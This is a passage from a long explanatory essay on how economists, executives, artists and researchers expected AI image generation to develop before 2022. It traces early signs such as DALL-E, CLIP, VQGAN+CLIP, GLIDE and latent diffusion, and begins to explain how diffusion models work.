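The figure of 0.042 is a model's estimate of the risk to fine artists, whom nobody had labelled by hand. The model learned from the labelled jobs which ratings went with jobs that the researchers considered safe, then estimated the risk to fine artists from their ratings. Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labelled jobs and testing its predictions on the rest. Over a hundred random splits, it averaged 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent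 pattern, but not that they were right about what would be difficult for computers.

Two years later, the British innovation charity Nesta published a sequel, *Creativity vs. Robots* (2015). Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne used the same kind of model to estimate how likely each occupation was to be creative. They trained it on 59 occupations that matched the British government's list of creative jobs and 61 that they judged uncreative. The model classed 21% of American employment and 24% of British employment as highly creative. Of the workers in that group, 86% in the United States and 87% in Britain were at low or no risk of automation, and none were at high risk.

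Nesta's report presented this as strong confirmation that creative jobs were safer, but it is weak confirmation at best. The American risk figures came from the 2013 study, and the British ones were converted from it. That study used originality and knowledge of the fine arts to help estimate which jobs were safe. Because the estimates were partly based on the assumption that original work was hard to automate, jobs with a lot of original work were bound to be rated low risk.

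Bakhshi and colleagues argued that computers do best when people can specify a task and measure success, whereas creative workers often can't say in advance what the finished product will be. They also pointed out that a film or a recording needs many people to coordinate their work. That is a good reason to doubt that software will soon replace a film crew, but it applies less to one person drawing a lighthouse.

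### Whether people really expected creative work to come last

On the day OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a piece titled *DALL•E 2* that AI seemed likely to affect different kinds of work in the opposite order to the one people had expected a decade earlier. The conventional wisdom had been that it would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, "and then maybe someday it could do creative work".

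This story suits someone launching an image generator, so it is worth checking against what people said at the time. The last part holds up well. Frey and Osborne's slides on their study, *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, list creativity and social intelligence as what humans would still be good for. Altman himself had said much the same well before 2022. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that he told a conference in 2014 that no computer was anywhere near handling cases that called for empathy, judgement or creativity.

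The first part, that physical work would be automated before cognitive work, is much less accurate. Frey and Osborne expected two waves of automation. The first would take most jobs in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support, which is cognitive work. Progress would then slow, partly because robots were still clumsy, and they placed many repair jobs in this middle period. Jobs that depended on creative or social intelligence would come last. They estimated a slightly lower risk for lawyers than for illustrators, and a far lower risk for plumbers than for bus drivers. Fortune's (2015) coverage of the Nesta report said automation was already replacing some journalists, lawyers, doctors and financial analysts. Altman's own example in 2014 was a computer doctor that would beat humans at crunching numbers.

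The view around 2014 was closer to "routine work first, creative and social work last" than to Altman's three stages, which were a later simplification. Not everyone shared that view. Kelly notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 an AI would be able to pass for an average educated person. Hertzmann wrote in 2018 that professional artists, whose work economists had considered among the safest, often worried about computers taking their jobs, and that he had been hearing this for decades.

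Altman's claim that the order had reversed was also premature in April 2022, because he based it on a comparison of two products at one moment. His evidence was that DALL-E 2 could produce a complete picture, while Copilot, a programming assistant, could help programmers but was far from writing a full program.

### Which premises the 2022 systems contradicted

Lovelace's objection and Frey and Osborne's forecast both assume that someone must be able to spell out how to do a creative job before a computer can do it. The 2022 systems contradicted this. OpenAI trained a network on captioned pictures without writing down what makes a picture of a corgi charming, and the network learned much of what people like in pictures because people had made the ones it was trained on.

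Frey and Osborne had described this route in other fields. They noted that Google could judge and improve its translation software by comparing its output with human translations of United Nations documents. They made an exception for creative work because they thought its values had to be stated, but a large enough collection of examples turned out to be a usable substitute.

Boden's original point has held up better than the use others made of it. The 2022 systems were far better at generating pictures than at picking out the ones worth having, and they left most of that judgement to the person who typed the prompt. They showed great skill at exploring styles, and could imitate hundreds on request, but gave little evidence of transforming them in Boden's sense.

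Some of the claims about technology in Hertzmann's essay held up poorly. In 2018 he wrote that computer art took considerable time and effort from a human artist, and would in all foreseeable cases. He also wrote that researchers had to start over whenever they wanted a program to do a new task. Four years later, someone with no training could type a sentence and get a finished picture, then type another and get a completely different one from the same model. Hertzmann changed his view in 2022, but his central premise never depended on these claims, because a skilled picture doesn't show that its maker deserves empathy. Such pictures don't refute Kelly's premise that an algorithm has no vision of the good either, although his comparison with a monkey is now a poor one.

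The predicted order of automation was wrong, at least for making pictures. In 2022 software could produce illustrations of a professional standard, while nearly all trucks still had drivers. But the 0.042 for fine artists and illustrators was the estimated probability that a computer could do the whole job, within a period that might run into the 2030s. The job also includes finding clients, working out what they want and talking them out of bad ideas, which text-to-image programs did not do.

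## What people expected in 2020 and 2021

The best evidence of how far the 2022 systems exceeded expectations is what people wrote before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Recollections are less useful, because someone who has used DALL-E 2 can't easily remember what they thought possible a year earlier.

### Forecasts, assumptions and silence

A forecast is a statement made in advance about what will happen and by when. "By the end of 2022, anyone will be able to type a sentence and get a picture good enough for a magazine" would have been a forecast, and we could now mark it correct. Without the date, it could never have been proved wrong, because it might still come true later. Without "good enough for a magazine", people could have argued that the first DALL-E already met it in January 2021. Careful forecasters also give a probability, because events they think have a one-in-five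 chance should still happen one time in five.

A background assumption is a belief about the future that people act on without stating it as a forecast. For example, an economist who uses taxi drivers to illustrate workers losing their jobs to AI may be assuming that drivers are at more risk than illustrators, or may have picked drivers only because they were the most familiar example. The choice is some evidence of what the economist expected, but it can't be scored for accuracy as a forecast can.

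It is even harder to infer what people expected from what they left out. In The Batch's *New Year Wishes From Fei-Fei Li, Harry Shum, Ayanna Howard, Ilya Sutskever*, the 30 December 2020 issue of an AI newsletter, six prominent people in the field described their hopes for 2021. Andrew Ng, who runs the newsletter, wanted companies to get better at putting models to practical use. Li wanted the US government to pay for computing power for universities, Howard wanted engineers to be trained in ethics, and Matthew Mattina wanted neural networks small enough for cheap medical devices. None of these four mentioned image generation, probably because they had one short essay each and cared more about something else. But they may also have thought that good text-to-image models were a long way off, or that they were close but unimportant.

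### Researchers and people who followed them

The other two contributors did write about pictures. OpenAI's Sutskever said that the next generation of models would be able to generate and edit images in response to text. This was correct but hardly a forecast, since OpenAI announced DALL-E six days later and he had surely seen its output. He did not say how good the images would be. He seemed to care about images mainly as a way to improve language models, which he hoped would "understand text better because of the many images they've seen".

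Harry Shum, who chaired the chatbot company XiaoIce, wrote that there were still tasks at which humans "continue to reign supreme — especially in the arts". In the same essay, he looked forward to more AI tools in 2021 that would help people express artistic ideas without years of training. He had a commercial interest in such tools, since XiaoIce already generated poems and paintings. He was right about who would want the tools, but he didn't suggest that they would soon rival trained artists.

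DALL-E surprised Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on it at OpenAI, too. According to CNN Business' *A radish in a tutu walking a dog*, he hadn't expected it to be so good at blending unrelated concepts into objects that looked functional, such as avocado-shaped chairs. He was also surprised that it could add a moustache to a vegetable and put it in a sensible place.

Outsiders disagreed about how surprising DALL-E was when OpenAI announced it in January 2021. On an online forum popular with people who think about the long-term course of AI, the person who shared the news called it cool but not especially surprising, given GPT-3 and Image GPT. OpenAI had shown Image GPT in June 2020. It treated a picture as a long sequence of pixels and could fill in a missing part. *Neurodigest* (2021), a monthly round-up of machine-learning news, also took Image GPT into account but said that with DALL-E,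 OpenAI had "exceeded all expectations".

It is easy to call something unsurprising after it has happened. To show successful foresight, the forum poster would have had to say before January 2021 what OpenAI's next image model would draw and how well. The poster did sensibly suggest watching how much a bigger version would improve, but gave no date and no estimate of the improvement.

One commenter, who had found little use for GPT-3's writing, replied that they could see DALL-E easily replacing all the stock photos and icons they used if it made larger images, and added that existing programs could do the enlarging. This was a bold forecast because it treated size as the only obstacle. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which it describes as producing more realistic and accurate images at four times the resolution.

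Another commenter compared DALL-E with X-LXMERT and a second text-to-image system from 2020. At best, those systems sometimes rendered the object and background in a caption, such as a zebra in a field, and left out everything else. DALL-E could also respond to instructions about the relative positions of objects, the camera angle and the time of day. The commenter guessed that DALL-E did better mostly because it was a hundred to a thousand times bigger and had more and better training data. They also noticed that OpenAI had shown no people apart from busts, and warned that scenes with people might be worse. Imagen had this weakness more than a year later.

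Much of the thread was about other things. The original poster was particularly interested in how a larger model would do on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests. Others argued about whether training on video and audio as well would bring human-level AI closer. Axios also presented DALL-E as a step towards machines with elements of general intelligence. So some of the people paying closest attention were treating the pictures as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, and had little reason to ask what would happen to illustration.

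Gwern (2021), in *January 2021 News*, a newsletter on AI and other subjects, attributed DALL-E and CLIP to "further blessings of scale", meaning the gains from training larger models on more data. Gwern stressed the fast pace of progress (GPT-3 was 249 days old and DALL-E 27) and wondered how many uses for the new models remained to be found. Gwern did not say when generated images would improve.

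Gwern's one technical guess was that GANs, then the leading method, might turn out to be a dead end. This was a good call, since diffusion models took over in 2022. But the rivals Gwern had in mind were models that predict a picture piece by piece, as the first DALL-E did, and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and reconstruct them. Despite having read so much of the research, Gwern didn't name diffusion as the likely winner.

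Other people had expected much less from scale. The blogger rhezab (2021) admitted in *On Dall-E*, published that September, to having been an OpenAI "hater" who used to tell people that all the company did was scale. rhezab had thought that larger models would still lack common-sense concepts and fail to generalise beyond what they had seen. The blogger wrote this assumption down only after giving it up, but before the 2022 systems appeared.

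### What Sam Altman said before DALL-E 2

Altman's views are better documented than most people's because he kept making predictions in public. In 2014 he thought computers were nowhere near being creative. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021), he predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. DALL-E was already two months old, but these predictions did not mention art or pictures.

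He was more specific that June, when the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him for *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021). Altman found it hard to say what AI would be able to do in 20 years, so Klein asked about ten. Altman thought people would by then be able to ask an AI for a contract, a diagnosis, a flight booking or a computer program. They could also ask for a film to their own description, including "an animated short or a photo realistic short". He summed this up as "most repetitive human work and some creative human work".

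This forecast has a deadline of 2031, but it doesn't include a date for good still pictures. He presumably expected those sooner, because a film needs thousands of pictures that are consistent with one another, but that could mean any time before 2031. His summary also kept some of the old expectation that repetitive work would be automated before creative work, with most of the repetitive work automated but only some of the creative work.

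On 13 June 2021, Sam Altman posted the tweet that people now cite as his successful prediction. According to SwipeFile's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024), he predicted that AI would lower the cost of work done on a computer faster than the cost of physical work, contrary to what people expected. He set no deadline, but he did specify which cost would fall faster, so the prediction could have turned out wrong.

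He deserves some credit for putting computer work ahead of physical work, but his tweet didn't distinguish between kinds of computer work. Illustration, bookkeeping, law and programming are all mostly computer work these days, so nobody could have worked out from the tweet that illustrators would feel the effects before bookkeepers. He didn't claim that creative work had moved ahead of other work until April 2022, when he had DALL-E 2 to show.

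Altman still treated art mostly as something for people to enjoy when he spoke at an online seminar early in 2022. In the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he expected the price of intellectual labour "to come way down", with enormous effects on wages. When an audience member asked how people would feel they were contributing to society if they no longer worked, Altman said he hoped AI tools would help them create "incredible new art", games and other things for each other. He also thought people would go on valuing things made by humans, as they value an original painting over a perfect replica. He didn't discuss what would happen to people who already made art for a living.

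### Artists and the people who pay them

On the day OpenAI announced DALL-E, the German artist Mario Klingemann, who makes art with neural networks, said he had thought he had at least ten years to prepare for a future where everyone has "instant anything digital on demand at home". He said it now looked more like five, according to HOLO's *AI Artist Mario Klingemann “Welcomes” OpenAI’s New Text-to-Image Generator* (2021).

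This is unusually valuable because it gives his estimates from both before and after he saw DALL-E. Afterwards, he roughly halved his expected wait, from 2031 at the earliest to about 2026. Even five years was too long for still pictures, since Stable Diffusion would run on a good gaming computer in August 2022, less than 20 months after his prediction. If "anything digital" also included films, games and music, five years wasn't obviously too long.

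Klingemann also said that only the lack of open access was stopping the internet from "overflowing in strange new memes". He thought the technology was already good enough for jokes, and that what happened next was up to OpenAI.

In *OpenAI brings you* (2021), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, someone who had worked on a puzzle game described how the team commissioned pictures of things like a cross between a lion and a butterfly. The team paid several freelancers to draw the same description, picked the one whose style they liked and ordered another 20 drawings. The commenter thought DALL-E could revolutionise that kind of work if it could keep to one style across a set. They guessed that a related idea, a program that could design a novelty kettle fit to be manufactured, was 5 to 20 years away.

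Another participant thought it would be "months, not years" before someone combined GPT-3 and DALL-E to fill Amazon with children's books. OpenAI never let outsiders use that version of DALL-E. The forecaster had considered how good the pictures were but apparently not whether anyone would be allowed to use the program.

A sceptic in the same discussion said that people already mourning stock photographers hadn't looked closely at DALL-E's pictures, which were tiny and full of oddities. The sceptic thought fixing this would be "a harder problem to solve than people realize", because reality is highly consistent and AI isn't. Their description of the pictures OpenAI had published was fair, and those were only the ones that CLIP had ranked highest. The sceptic's forecast had no date, so we can't say that it failed, but it would have been a poor guide to the next fifteen months.

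An anonymous blogger took an intermediate position in *DALL-E - The future of image generative networks?*, posted before OpenAI had published its paper on the model. As long as the idea wasn't too weird, the blogger thought, DALL-E did at least as well as a half-hearted contest on a site like 99designs, where designers compete for a client's fee. The blogger was generous to the first DALL-E in writing that "it can replace mediocre art", but still didn't expect it to replace good art.

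### Journalists and economists

Several journalists saw a threat to commercial art straight away. Engadget's *OpenAI's DALL-E app generates images from just a description* described a limited system that sometimes produced "weird or crappy images" but had "vast potential to disrupt fields like stock photography and illustration" if developed further. It named the right occupations more than a year ahead. But the claim was only about what might happen, and it would have been just as true if the disruption had taken until 2040. The Star's *When AI gets creative* (March 2021) was similarly open-ended about a possible "major boon for the future of design".

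OpenAI said it planned to study how models like DALL-E might affect society. ETCentric's *OpenAI Unveils AI-Powered DALL-E Text-to-Image Generator* (2021) lists the "economic impact on certain work processes and professions" among the topics to be studied. OpenAI acknowledged that some jobs might be affected but did not say which.

People who were amazed didn't necessarily make forecasts either. Willison called the DALL-E examples "astonishing" on the day they came out. The Next Web's *Here's how OpenAI's magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) said that a jaw-dropping machine-learning paper or demonstration seemed to appear every few months, and that this month's was DALL-E. Someone amazed this regularly might reasonably expect another shock before long, but they wouldn't know whether it would come from pictures, protein folding or a better chatbot.

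Economists were still using older examples. At the GovAI seminar, William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, said that AI differed from earlier technology in the expected speed of change, and imagined driverless cars putting every Uber and Lyft driver out of work overnight. Drivers had also been near the high-risk end in Frey and Osborne's study. Gale's examples of work that would resist fast improvement were haircuts, then healthcare and education. He didn't mention artists in either group. He had said that he was no expert on AI and had read a few pieces about it that week, so his examples are a fair sample of what a well-informed outsider had picked up.

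Formal surveys of AI researchers had found similar expectations. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2016. Its combined estimates were that machines would be able to drive a truck by 2027 and write a bestselling book by 2049.

### Who expected what

| Who | When | What they expected | Kind of evidence | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Shum, XiaoIce | December 2020 | People stay supreme in the arts, with more AI tools to help them | Assumption, plus a hope | 2021, for the tools |
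| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | December 2020 | Models that generate and edit images from text | Forecast with inside knowledge | Next generation of models |
| Mario Klingemann, artist | January 2021 | "Instant anything digital" at home | Forecast | About 2026 (earlier view: 2031 or later) |
| Commenter on an AI forum | January 2021 | DALL-E replaces stock photos and icons, if its images get larger | Conditional forecast | No date |
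| Participant in *OpenAI brings you* | January 2021 | Mass-produced children's books using DALL-E | Forecast | Months |
| Sceptic in the same discussion | January 2021 | Realistic, consistent pictures are harder than people think | Undated forecast | No date |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2021 | Short films on request and some creative work | Forecast | 2031 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2021 | Computer work gets cheaper faster than physical work | Forecast of an order | No date |
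| William Gale, economist | Early 2022 | Drivers as the example of displaced workers | Assumption | No date |

Nobody in the table gave a probability, or a date by which an untrained person could type a request and get a still picture of professional quality. Klingemann came closest, but he was not a typical artist. He had worked with neural networks for years and was watching for something like DALL-E, whereas a book-cover illustrator who had never heard of a GAN would have had no ten-year estimate to revise.

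## Early signs in 2021

An early sign is public information that should have led an informed person at the time to expect a program that produced professional-quality pictures on request sooner than they had before. A sign is strong if it was much more likely to appear if such pictures were a year or two away than if they were ten years away. Suppose someone in January 2021 put the odds at four to one against such pictures by the end of 2022, then saw something four times as likely if they were coming by then as if they weren't. Their odds should have moved to even. News that was equally likely either way should not have changed their odds.

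### The first DALL-E

The month after OpenAI announced DALL-E, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) explained how the company had trained it. One network turned pictures into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and back, with 8,192 possible codes for each cell. It learned what the codes stood for by training to rebuild pictures as accurately as possible. A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, predicted the codes. It had 12 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and learned from 250 million captioned pictures.

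Compression left the transformer with 192 times fewer values to predict than if it had worked on pixels, but it also lost fine detail. Fur, thin lines and the writing on shopfronts often came out blurred or distorted even when the compression network was only compressing and rebuilding a real photograph. A careful reader could therefore tell that much of the blur in DALL-E's pictures came from this network, which could be replaced. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by slightly blurring both the real and the generated pictures. DALL-E then beat all the earlier systems they compared it with on a standard measure of resemblance to real photographs.

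The Allen Institute's X-LXMERT had also drawn with a fixed visual vocabulary four months earlier, though on a much coarser grid. The big change with DALL-E was scale. OpenAI's preliminary experiments used 3.3 million captioned pictures and models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The final version used about 75 times as much data and was ten times as large. Human judges found DALL-E's pictures more realistic than those of DF-GAN, a leading GAN, in 90% of cases, even though DF-GAN had trained on the captions in COCO, the standard test collection, and DALL-E had not. The paper concluded that scale might be a useful driver of further progress.

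Most people remember the armchair in the shape of an avocado. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, described chairs that looked like halved avocados, with pillows for the stones. The prompt didn't mention a pillow, but it is a sensible equivalent of the stone in a chair. The same model also drew foxes in the style of clay animation and fairly photorealistic views of San Francisco. This range gave good reason to doubt that each new kind of subject needed a new project, as one might have concluded from AARON or the Belamy portrait.

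OpenAI acknowledged DALL-E's faults. As captions named more objects, DALL-E tended to mix up the objects' colours, and its success rate fell sharply. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning could result in no correct pictures. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. It did far worse than the best specialised system on a collection of bird photographs.

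The biggest uncertainty came from the lack of access. Visitors to OpenAI's page could change parts of the captions, but only to options with ready-made pictures, so they couldn't test DALL-E on their own requests.

Still, many people saw the pictures, which were covered by local news sites and by the culture magazine Dazed, in *This AI will turn your weird descriptions into actual images*. Researchers paid attention too. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, a paper from October 2021, treated DALL-E's ability to make coherent pictures from rearranged words as an established result, and examined whether a model could learn a similar ability from images alone.

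### CLIP and how it scores a match

CLIP can't draw anything. It scores captions against pictures using two networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns the caption into a list of the same length. We can think of each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The score depends on the angle between the arrows:

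score = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

Here I is the picture's list of numbers and T is the caption's. I · T multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |I| and |T| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The networks learned where to point their arrows from 400 million captioned pictures. OpenAI collected these by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 results for each, so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out the rest. Each training batch contained 32,768 pictures with their captions, which gives just over a billion possible combinations of a picture and a caption, of which only 32,768 are correct. Training raised the scores of the correct combinations and lowered the others.

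The researchers had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write all sorts of things next to a photograph. Choosing the right caption from a batch was easier to learn and taught the networks much the same connections. CLIP could then sort the photographs in ImageNet, the collection behind DeepDream's dogs, as accurately as a well-known network trained on that collection, even though CLIP had used none of its 1.28 million labelled training examples.

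By itself, CLIP was a sign of progress in recognising pictures. It also became a sign of progress in making them because OpenAI released it for free. Hobbyists who could never have collected 400 million captioned pictures could now use a program that had already learned from such a collection what "sunset" or "watercolour" looks like.

### VQGAN+CLIP and its artists

Within about a day of CLIP's release, people were using it to steer image generators that had not been built to take prompts. Ryan Murdock and Mario Klingemann, the artist who had just halved his forecast because of DALL-E, were among the first. Within a couple of weeks, Murdock released The Big Sleep, which used CLIP to steer DeepMind's BigGAN and was named partly after DeepDream. Charlie Snell, who followed the scene as it grew, recounted this history in *Alien Dreams*, a blog post for ML Berkeley, a machine-learning group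 at the University of California, Berkeley.

In early April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson, who was also writing and sharing code for AI art, began using a newer generator called VQGAN. Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, who later led the work on Stable Diffusion, had built it in Heidelberg with Björn Ommer. Like the first part of DALL-E, VQGAN turns a picture into a grid of codes and back, but they had trained it partly as a GAN, which kept the details sharper.

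Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *VQGAN-CLIP*, a paper that appeared about a year after the code:

1. Start with a random image and let VQGAN represent it as a grid of numbers.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture, by cropping, flipping, tinting or adding noise.
3. Use CLIP to compare each copy with the prompt, and average the results.
4. Calculate how a small change to each number in the grid would affect that average, and shift all the numbers a little in the direction that improves the match.
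5. Turn the new grid into a picture and repeat, 400 times in the paper's experiments.

Feedback from a single picture is noisy, so the method averages it over the altered copies. Step 4 also includes a small penalty on large numbers in the grid, because patches of unwanted texture tended to survive without it. The full quantity to minimize is the mismatch that CLIP measures plus α × (z₁² + … + z_N²)/N, where the z's are the numbers in the grid and α sets the strength of the penalty.

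Like DeepDream, VQGAN+CLIP changed only the picture, but its users could guide the changes by typing a sentence. The loop favoured any change that raised CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the sentence, whether or not the change made sense in the picture. Max Woolf, a data scientist who writes the blog minimaxir, started from a photograph of himself and asked for *Starry Night* by Vincent van Gogh. The result had the painting's colours and brushwork, but it also gave him a beard.

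Anyone with a web browser could try this, because Crowson and others shared the method as notebooks, which are web pages that run code on Google's computers. In August 2021, Woolf simplified one so that it needed fewer clicks and worked on a phone. A small picture took at least a couple of minutes even on expensive hardware, and he thought this was the main obstacle to selling the pictures as a service.

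The most informative discovery of the year was that changing the wording of a prompt could improve the picture without any new code. According to ML Berkeley, a member of EleutherAI's Discord server found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and CLIP's training data probably included many polished game scenes with the engine's name in the caption. People were soon adding "trending on artstation", after a website where professional illustrators show their work. In January, OpenAI had already noticed that putting "professional high quality" before "illustration" sometimes improved DALL-E's results, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI brings you*.

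The same networks could produce a murky dreamscape or something like concept art for a game, depending on a few words that nobody had thought to try for months. People should have realized that the pictures they had already seen understated what the system could do. By August, Woolf thought his own results were getting close to video-game concept art, after he combined an artist's name, a quality keyword and a negative instruction to avoid green and white.

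The system could also imitate living and dead artists by name, which mattered a great deal to illustrators a year later. Crowson and colleagues asked it for a painting by each of six well-known artists and ran the results through Google's reverse image search. In every case, the closest match was a real painting by that artist. But the pictures often lacked a coherent subject. Even Snell, an enthusiast, described them as weird and abstract, and less precise than DALL-E's.

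Many artists were drawn to CLIP images because they were weird. In February 2022, six weeks before DALL-E 2, the curator Elliott (2022) wrote in *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI* that CLIP had arrived just as artists and audiences were tiring of the realism of GANs. People were selling the results as NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that were then in fashion. Klingemann's project Botto, which generated pictures in response to votes from its community, made $1 million within weeks. Elliott saw a new surreal style and perhaps "yet another medium for artists to master". This was a fair description of what artists were doing with CLIP, but anyone who thought of CLIP art as a style had little reason to expect convincing product photographs by the summer.

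### GLIDE and latent diffusion

Two papers from December 2021 were direct precursors of the 2022 systems. Both used diffusion, a method that had already shown some promise to specialists. The Decoder's *OpenAI GLIDE* reports that OpenAI's diffusion models had beaten GANs on image quality in May. In August, Crowson released a notebook that used CLIP to steer a diffusion model. Woolf found the notebook's pictures more realistic than VQGAN's but less fantastical.

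*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's successor to DALL-E. Human judges found GLIDE's pictures more photorealistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time, even though CLIP was used to pick the best of DALL-E's pictures but not GLIDE's. GLIDE used the same training data as DALL-E, about the same amount of computing and fewer than half as many parameters. The improvement therefore came from a better method, which OpenAI had yet to try at a larger scale.

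GLIDE could also edit images. The researchers generated a cosy living room, then erased one area at a time and typed what should go there, adding a corgi painting, a coffee table and a vase of flowers. It failed mostly on strange requests, such as a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels, which would matter little to someone who wanted a picture for a brochure.

Ramesh, who worked on both systems at OpenAI, told VentureBeat (2023) that he and his colleagues had not expected the drastic improvement that came when Nichol tried a form of guidance, a way of pushing a diffusion model's output closer to the prompt. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, said in the same article that diffusion was a breakthrough "most of us working in the area did not see". Both were speaking after the event, but people have little reason to exaggerate how much they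 missed in their own field.

OpenAI withheld the full GLIDE model that produced these results, citing the risk of disinformation and deepfakes, and released only a version with 300 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size. It removed pictures of people from that version's training data. Crowson and colleagues asked for access to the full GLIDE and DALL-E and were refused, and complained that the only evidence for either was the word of OpenAI's employees. They compared their own system, VQGAN+CLIP, with the small GLIDE on twelve prompts. Raters gave VQGAN+CLIP an average of 4.6 out of 5 for matching the prompt, and the better of two GLIDE versions 3.3. Crowson and colleagues had chosen the prompts, so the test wasn't neutral, but it suggests that someone who tried the free GLIDE over Christmas could easily have concluded that hobbyists were ahead of OpenAI.

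The second paper, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), presented a way to train diffusion models with less computing. Training the best ones often took the equivalent of hundreds of days on a single graphics processor, which few laboratories could afford. The researchers ran diffusion on a compressed form of the picture instead of on its pixels, and published their code and trained models. Stable Diffusion grew out of this work eight months later.

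The importance of Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion paper was much harder to see at the time. Text-to-image was one of several uses in the paper, alongside generating faces and bedrooms, enlarging photographs and filling in missing areas. They called their text-to-image results "preliminary" and expected them to improve with a larger text component and better captions. Their model had 645 million parameters, so there was a lot of room to scale it up. A reader could have guessed that photorealistic pictures would soon be cheap as well as possible, but only by combining a remark in this technical paper with GLIDE's results.

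News of GLIDE mainly reached people who already followed AI. On 24 December, the AI news site Synced called text-to-image one of the year's most active fields in *OpenAI Releases GLIDE* (2021), and contrasted GLIDE with its predecessor, which had received wide mainstream coverage. *More Realistic Pictures From Text*, a newsletter item, described GLIDE as an upgrade to DALL-E. On 3 January, the hobbyist van Elteren still presented the basic idea as news in *Playing around with GLIDE image model* (2022). After saying that computers could describe a picture, van Elteren asked, "But did you know the other way around is now also possible?"

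Pease (2022), a market analyst, gave the most perceptive reading of GLIDE in *Catching Up with Generative Computer Vision in the New Year*. He called it an "easy-to-miss" development and said that photorealistic generated content was now a matter of when, not if. He imagined marketing teams producing whole campaigns with it. He gave no date, and he thought the computing cost would probably delay everyday use for some time. He found it a little comforting that not everyone with a computer could quickly make a photorealistic picture of whatever they imagined, a limit that lasted about seven more months.

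### Other laboratories and the first popular apps

OpenAI decided not to release DALL-E, but the model didn't depend on any secret of the company's, and other groups soon built similar systems. In May 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing presented CogView. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, it had 4 billion parameters and combined the same two parts as DALL-E. *Vision-Language Intelligence* (2022) reports that another group adapted DALL-E's method to make video from text in a system called GODIVA, then built a single model for text, images and video. In November the chip company Nvidia released GauGAN2, which was still based on a GAN. The Chinese search company Baidu followed at the end of December with ERNIE-ViLG, which had 10 billion parameters.

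None of these made pictures as convincing as GLIDE's, but they are evidence about how hard the problem was. When several groups can reproduce a result within months, it probably doesn't depend on one team's talent, and one company's caution is unlikely to delay it for long.

Ordinary users were more likely to encounter the technology on a phone. Late in 2021 the Canadian start-up Wombo, known for an app that made selfies sing, launched Dream. Users typed a few words, chose a style and watched a picture form. The app was quick and popular, which answered Woolf's doubt about whether anyone could offer such pictures as a service. The pictures were colourful and dreamlike, but they rarely had a coherent face or hand.

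### Which signs were strongest

The list below ranks the signs by how much people at the time should have learned from each about the quality of future images, so latent diffusion ranks lower than its later influence would suggest.

| Rank | Sign | Main reason to expect better pictures soon | Who was likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLIDE | Photorealism from the same data and computing as DALL-E | Specialists |
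| 2 | The first DALL-E | One model for almost any subject, improved by scale | The general public |
| 3 | VQGAN+CLIP | Large gains from wording alone, on free software | Digital artists and hobbyists |
| 4 | Latent diffusion | Much lower costs, with text-to-image barely explored | Specialists |
| 5 | CogView, ERNIE-ViLG and similar models | Several laboratories could do it | Specialists |
| 6 | Wombo Dream | People wanted to use it | The general public |

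CLIP has no row of its own because its value as a sign came from what people built with it. GLIDE ranks above DALL-E because it removed the most obvious remaining doubt, which was whether the pictures could ever look real. That order is debatable, since DALL-E was the bigger surprise and gave eleven months' more warning to anyone who took seriously what it showed about scale in January.

The signs that reached the public came in a misleading order. Someone might have seen the avocado armchair on the news in January, a neat, recognisable chair, then tried Dream on a phone in December and got a swirl of colour with something like a chair in it. They could reasonably have thought that the technology had stood still, or that the armchair had been a lucky pick.

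## How the 2022 systems work

GLIDE and latent diffusion, both published in December 2021, already used most of the techniques behind the systems that amazed people the following year. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models, and all use guidance to keep the image close to the prompt. They differ in how they process the prompt and in how they avoid the computation needed to run diffusion on a full-sized picture.

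### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The method began with an idea from statistical physics. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* to destroy the structure in data by adding noise in many small steps, and to train a model to undo the steps one at a time.

The noise has to be added in small steps. If you add only a little noise from a bell curve, the slightly cleaner pictures that the result could have come from also approximately follow a bell curve, so the model only has to learn that curve's centre and spread. If you cover a photograph of a cat in noise all at once, the result could have come from a photograph of anything, and describing all the possibilities is as hard as the original problem.

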